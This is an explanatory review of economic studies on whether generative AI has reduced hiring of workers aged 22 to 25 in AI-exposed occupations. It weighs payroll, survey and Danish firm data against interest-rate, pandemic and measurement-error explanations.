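Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's automation and augmentation labels. For workers aged 22 to 25, an increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's automated Claude use is associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The association weakens steadily with age. Collaborative use is not associated with lower growth, and for workers in their forties it is associated with slightly faster growth. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why the effects of an interest-rate shock would vary with how people use Claude. But the labels have the same problems as all log classifications,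 and occupations with a lot of automated use, such as programming, may have been hurt by other things.

Base pay grew at similar rates in occupations more and less exposed to AI. This is weak evidence against an AI effect, since lower demand for workers should eventually reduce their pay. But employers are often slow to cut wages, and the data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

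### What happens when researchers adjust for other causes

The next table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed. Each figure is the difference in employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points:

| Adjusted for | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
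| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or computer occupations, so a correction after technology companies overhired during the pandemic is unlikely to explain all of it.

Adjusting for education makes much more difference. With all three adjustments, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, but both are imprecise. For the firms tracked since 2018, the range of plausible values runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to a gain of about 3, so the adjusted results don't rule out an effect from AI.

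Whether to adjust for education depends on what an occupation's share of graduates is a proxy for. If AI replaces knowledge that people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The adjustment is right if the pandemic disrupted students' schooling and made recent graduates less attractive to employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the results with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range. They also find a gap in occupations with few graduates, so poor schooling at college is unlikely to be the full explanation.

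The older headline figures of 13% and 16% now deserve less weight than they first received. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that after they improved their data processing, the estimates that control for changes at each firm became more sensitive to how they set up the analysis, though the direction of the results stayed the same.

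### Interest rates and the timing of the decline

In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet give the main rival explanation, rising interest rates. They examined 238 million American job postings and found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve began raising rates that March.

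They also argue that firms could not have replaced junior staff with AI so quickly. Almost half the decline in software engineering and customer service, the Stanford study's two example occupations, had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had made ChatGPT's model available through its API only that March, and it did not release a business version with security guarantees until August.

This is a convincing objection to blaming AI for the early decline, and the Stanford researchers largely accept it. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that once they control for changes at each firm, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier losses at least partly to other causes.

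They are less persuaded that interest rates explain the rest. Using estimates by Gregor Zens and colleagues of how employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, they find that occupations exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet, who look at industries instead, consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to borrowing costs. These industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

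Neither side has a good measure of how the 2022 rate rises affected young office workers. The Zens estimates come from before 2020, mostly reflect goods-producing industries, and do not separate workers by age. The evidence in the table's second row therefore weakens the interest-rate explanation but does not rule it out.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also question why the study finds a decline only among the young. Older age groups gain members as younger colleagues age into them, but the group aged 22 to 25 depends almost entirely on new hires. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires nobody and lays nobody off for a year, it will have no 22-year-olds left. The group aged 22 to 25 will have shrunk by a quarter, while the older groups will be the same size. A general hiring freeze can therefore look like a problem that affects only beginners. Consistent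 with this, postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs by more than this arithmetic can explain. They find a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree, where people start work at more varied ages. They also stress that the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

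The gap's continued growth is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single lasting cut in hiring takes years to have its full effect on the size of an age group. Suppose everybody enters an occupation at 22, and employers cut hiring by 20% and keep it at that level. After one year, only one of the four ages in the group is smaller, so the group has shrunk by 5%. It shrinks by another 5% of its original size each year until the fourth, and then stops. This would produce a gap of about 13% after 32 months and 18% after 43 months, close to the 15% and 19% in the payroll data.

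A widening gap therefore shows that hiring has stayed low, which is hard to explain by a temporary rise in interest rates. But it doesn't show that AI's effect is getting stronger. If the gap is still widening well into 2027, a single cut in hiring in late 2022 will no longer be enough to explain it.

### The pandemic and remote work

Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, partly because people could do many of those jobs from home, so some of the later decline is a return to normal. For young workers, the most exposed fifth of occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. It has since lost about 30 points, returning to its 2018–19 position around November 2022 and then falling about 17 points below it.

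A simple reversal should have ended there, so this is good evidence that pandemic hiring isn't the full explanation. It doesn't rule out lasting changes that began with the pandemic, such as remote work, which may make it harder for managers to train beginners. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP records and still found the link. Lambert and Schindler used different data, from job postings and online professional profiles, but nobody has yet fully explained the disagreement.

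The two causes are hard to separate because the same jobs tend to suit both. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports the same overlap in France, where jobs that people can do remotely are also easier to automate.

Output data provide another test for a slump. INSEE (2026), the French statistical office, notes that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States, while value added (the value of what the industry produces, minus the goods and services it buys in) has been rising. If customers had stopped buying software, value added should have fallen too. AI could explain this pattern, but so could overhiring, if firms took on too many programmers in 2021 and then found they could manage with fewer.

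### Does the gap appear outside ADP's customers?

ADP's customers are larger than the average American employer, and the study's sample contains more AI-exposed workers than the economy does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the ADP data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth fell behind those in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data and 2.2 points in the survey. The survey's range of plausible values is from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point gain, so a national gap as large as ADP's was very unlikely in those years.

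The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23.1 points in ADP and 21.3 in the survey. They diverge mainly in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young exposed workers gaining ground. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration, which altered the survey's weights. The decline seems real in much office-based business, but the 19% figure doesn't seem to apply to the American economy as a whole.

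Atkinson and Yamco at the Dallas Fed also find a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and suggest that the effect on the overall unemployment rate has been slight. In their data, employment fell mainly because fewer people moved straight into a job from outside the workforce, as new graduates do. Unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 rose from a 54-year low of 5.5% in spring 2023 to 8.2% in December 2025, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Measuring from that low makes the rise look worse, since unemployment rarely stays at such a level.

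A Statistics Canada study suggests that AI is not necessarily to blame for young people's difficulty finding work in Canada, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. That suggests a common cause, though AI could still have made the fall larger in exposed jobs.

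France looks more like the United States. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29.

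But fewer French contracts are also ending, and firms that report intensive AI use have about the same total employment as other firms. As in the American payroll data, the change is in who gets hired and is hard to see in headcounts.

### What happened at firms that adopted AI

If AI caused the decline, it should be largest at the firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this with their linked Danish data. They found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found in the United States. The decline did not come from workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Employment, hiring and departures at those workplaces did not change relative to other workplaces, even for early-career workers. The results were the same where employers also provided chatbots and training.

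The Danish evidence is the strongest against AI as the cause because it directly compares adopters with non-adopters. Denmark is also a reasonable place to look for effects, since hiring and firing are about as easy there as in the United States and workers in the two countries use AI at similar rates.

This evidence has limits. The employment records end in December 2024, only two years after ChatGPT's launch and in the year when the American decline first became significant with firm-level controls. Adopters are also hard to separate from non-adopters, because about 40% of workers had used chatbots for work even where employers did not promote them. And AI could reduce the hiring of beginners at firms that count as non-adopters, either because those firms expect AI to do beginners' work soon or because they have lost customers to a competitor that uses it.

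Humlum and Vestergaard did find one change among individual users, who were more likely than non-users to have switched occupations. Those who switched tended to enter better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Too few people switched to raise average earnings. People who learn new tools early may be more likely to change jobs anyway.

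Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't repeat the Danish test because ADP removes firms' identities from the data. They compared states instead, and found that employment of young exposed workers fell most where Claude use is highest relative to the workforce. In those states, it fell by about 19% in the most exposed fifth. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but states with a lot of Claude use may also have more technology companies and remote work.

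### How Anthropic builds observed exposure

In a study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory combined the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues with recorded use of Claude. A task counts only if its exposure score is above zero and Claude's logs contain enough work-related use for it. Fully automated use gets full weight and collaborative use gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

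The table applies this to the medical secretary, with invented figures:

| Task | Share of working time | Use in Claude's logs | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer telephones | 30% | Too little to count | 0 | 0 |
| Schedule appointments | 25% | Collaborative | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Complete claim forms | 20% | Automated | 1 | 20% |
| Greet visitors | 15% | None | 0 | 0 |
| Transmit records | 10% | Too little to count | 0 | 0 |

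Her observed exposure is 32.5%. In the real data, computer programmers score highest, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. Across computer and mathematical occupations, Claude covers 33% of tasks, although language models could in theory speed up 94%.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among workers whose exposure score is zero. The gap has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that their method would detect a change of about 1 percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group is around 3%, so the method should detect a doubling like the one in the 2007 to 2009 recession.

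Unemployment figures could easily miss a hiring slowdown, because a graduate who never finds a first job has no previous occupation to classify and may not be looking for work. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured the monthly rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs. The rate held steady at about 2% in unexposed occupations but fell by about half a percentage point in the most exposed. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate for exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level. They found no such drop among people over 25.

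This result agrees with the payroll study and comes from a different source, the Current Population Survey. But it is only just statistically significant, and some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, taken other work or gone back to college.

Massenkoff and McCrory also compared their measure with the government's job projections for 2024 to 2034. An occupation with 10 points more observed exposure has projected growth 0.6 points lower. The scores of Eloundou and colleagues alone show no such relationship. Massenkoff and McCrory take this as some support for their measure, but the support is modest because the projections are forecasts, and they note that past government forecasts have been only slightly better than extending earlier trends. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the measure to match the American workforce instead of Claude's users, the relationship shrank by about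 45%.

### How much depends on the AI measure

Exposure scores only partly predict how much AI people use in each occupation, and some predict it much better than others, so the choice of score matters. Bick and colleagues compared several well-known scores with adoption rates from their own survey. Depending on the score, exposure explains between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks.

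Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their exposure scores predict, which Bick and colleagues think may reflect limited technical skills or rules on privacy. For example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues list receptionists among jobs with relatively high exposure, but only 7.6% of receptionists use generative AI at work. Adoption rates are a better guide to who uses AI than to whom it replaces. If employment of young receptionists falls, the cause may have nothing to do with AI, or employers may have installed an automated phone system, which a survey of the remaining receptionists' AI use could miss.

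Measures built from chat logs have a different weakness. Bick and colleagues think they are likely to be inaccurate because misclassified chats raise the scores of the wrong occupations.

Lindenlaub and colleagues (2026) propose using comparative advantage instead, which means being better at one task relative to others. Suppose AI writes letters ten times as fast as a secretary but handles phone calls only slightly faster. A clinic that can't afford to use AI for everything gains most by giving it the letters and leaving the calls to the secretary, even though AI is faster at both. A score based only on what AI can do would rate both tasks as exposed.

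Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures of exposure. With each one, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by between 10% and 13%. The finding therefore does not depend on a single measure, but the measures could share errors, since most of them rate office work as highly exposed.

### How errors hide effects or create them

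Random errors in a measure make a real effect look smaller. Suppose there are 20 occupations of equal size, and AI cuts employment by 10% in ten of them (the high group) and changes nothing in the other ten (the low group). With a perfect measure, the gap between the groups would be 10 percentage points. If the measure puts three randomly chosen occupations from each group into the other, the measured high group contains seven that shrank and three that did not, so its average change is −7%. The measured low group's average is −3%, and the gap falls to 4 points.

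Systematic mistakes in measuring exposure can make AI appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose AI has no effect on any of the 20 occupations, but higher interest rates cut employment by 10% in four computing occupations. Two of the four are highly exposed to AI and two are not, so a perfect measure would find no gap between the groups. A measure based on a log full of programmers' conversations might put all four in the high group. That group's average would then be −4% and the other's zero, which is again a gap of 4 points.

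Yin and Ogut describe the distortion with a formula. In large samples, a regression on a score from a company's log gives

estimate = β × λκ ÷ (λ²κ + 1)

Here β is the true effect of exposure on employment, λ is how much the score rises when true exposure rises by one unit, and κ is the variation in true exposure divided by the variation in random error. If the company's users matched the workforce, λ would be 1, and with κ = 10 the estimate would be 91% of the true effect. With the same κ, it would be 143% if λ were ½ and 49% if λ were 2.

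Collecting more conversations from the same product doesn't fix this, because λ depends on who uses the product. The formula also assumes that errors in the score are unrelated to other causes of job losses. In the computing example they are related, so an effect can appear even when β is zero.

### What would settle the question

Linking records of AI adoption to payrolls would help most, as Goldschlag proposes for government data. ADP could match its customers to data on their AI spending without revealing who they are. Extending the Danish study past 2024 would be even better than the ADP match, because the study already has both kinds of data and covers the right occupations.

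Researchers also need cases in which the date of adoption has little to do with a firm's prospects. A randomised experiment or a staggered rollout could provide them. For example, a company that sells billing software to clinics might add AI to their systems over 18 months, in an order set by its technicians. If AI reduces hiring, each clinic should hire fewer junior secretaries after its switch, whereas a change in interest rates would affect all the clinics at about the same time.

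Even that comparison would miss effects on other employers. A clinic that gets AI early might win patients from one still waiting for it, which would make AI look better for jobs than it is. Researchers could capture such effects by comparing whole towns or regions where most clinics switched early with those where most switched later.

They would also need to follow people, not only firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would be frequent records of everyone in employment, with ages and occupations. National registers that also include education would be better still, because they would show which graduates no employer had hired. If graduates had found equally good work in less exposed jobs, much of the 19% gap would reflect a shift to other careers. The case that AI was harming young workers would be much stronger if many were still out of work or in worse-paid jobs, and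 the shortfall was largest where local employers had adopted AI.
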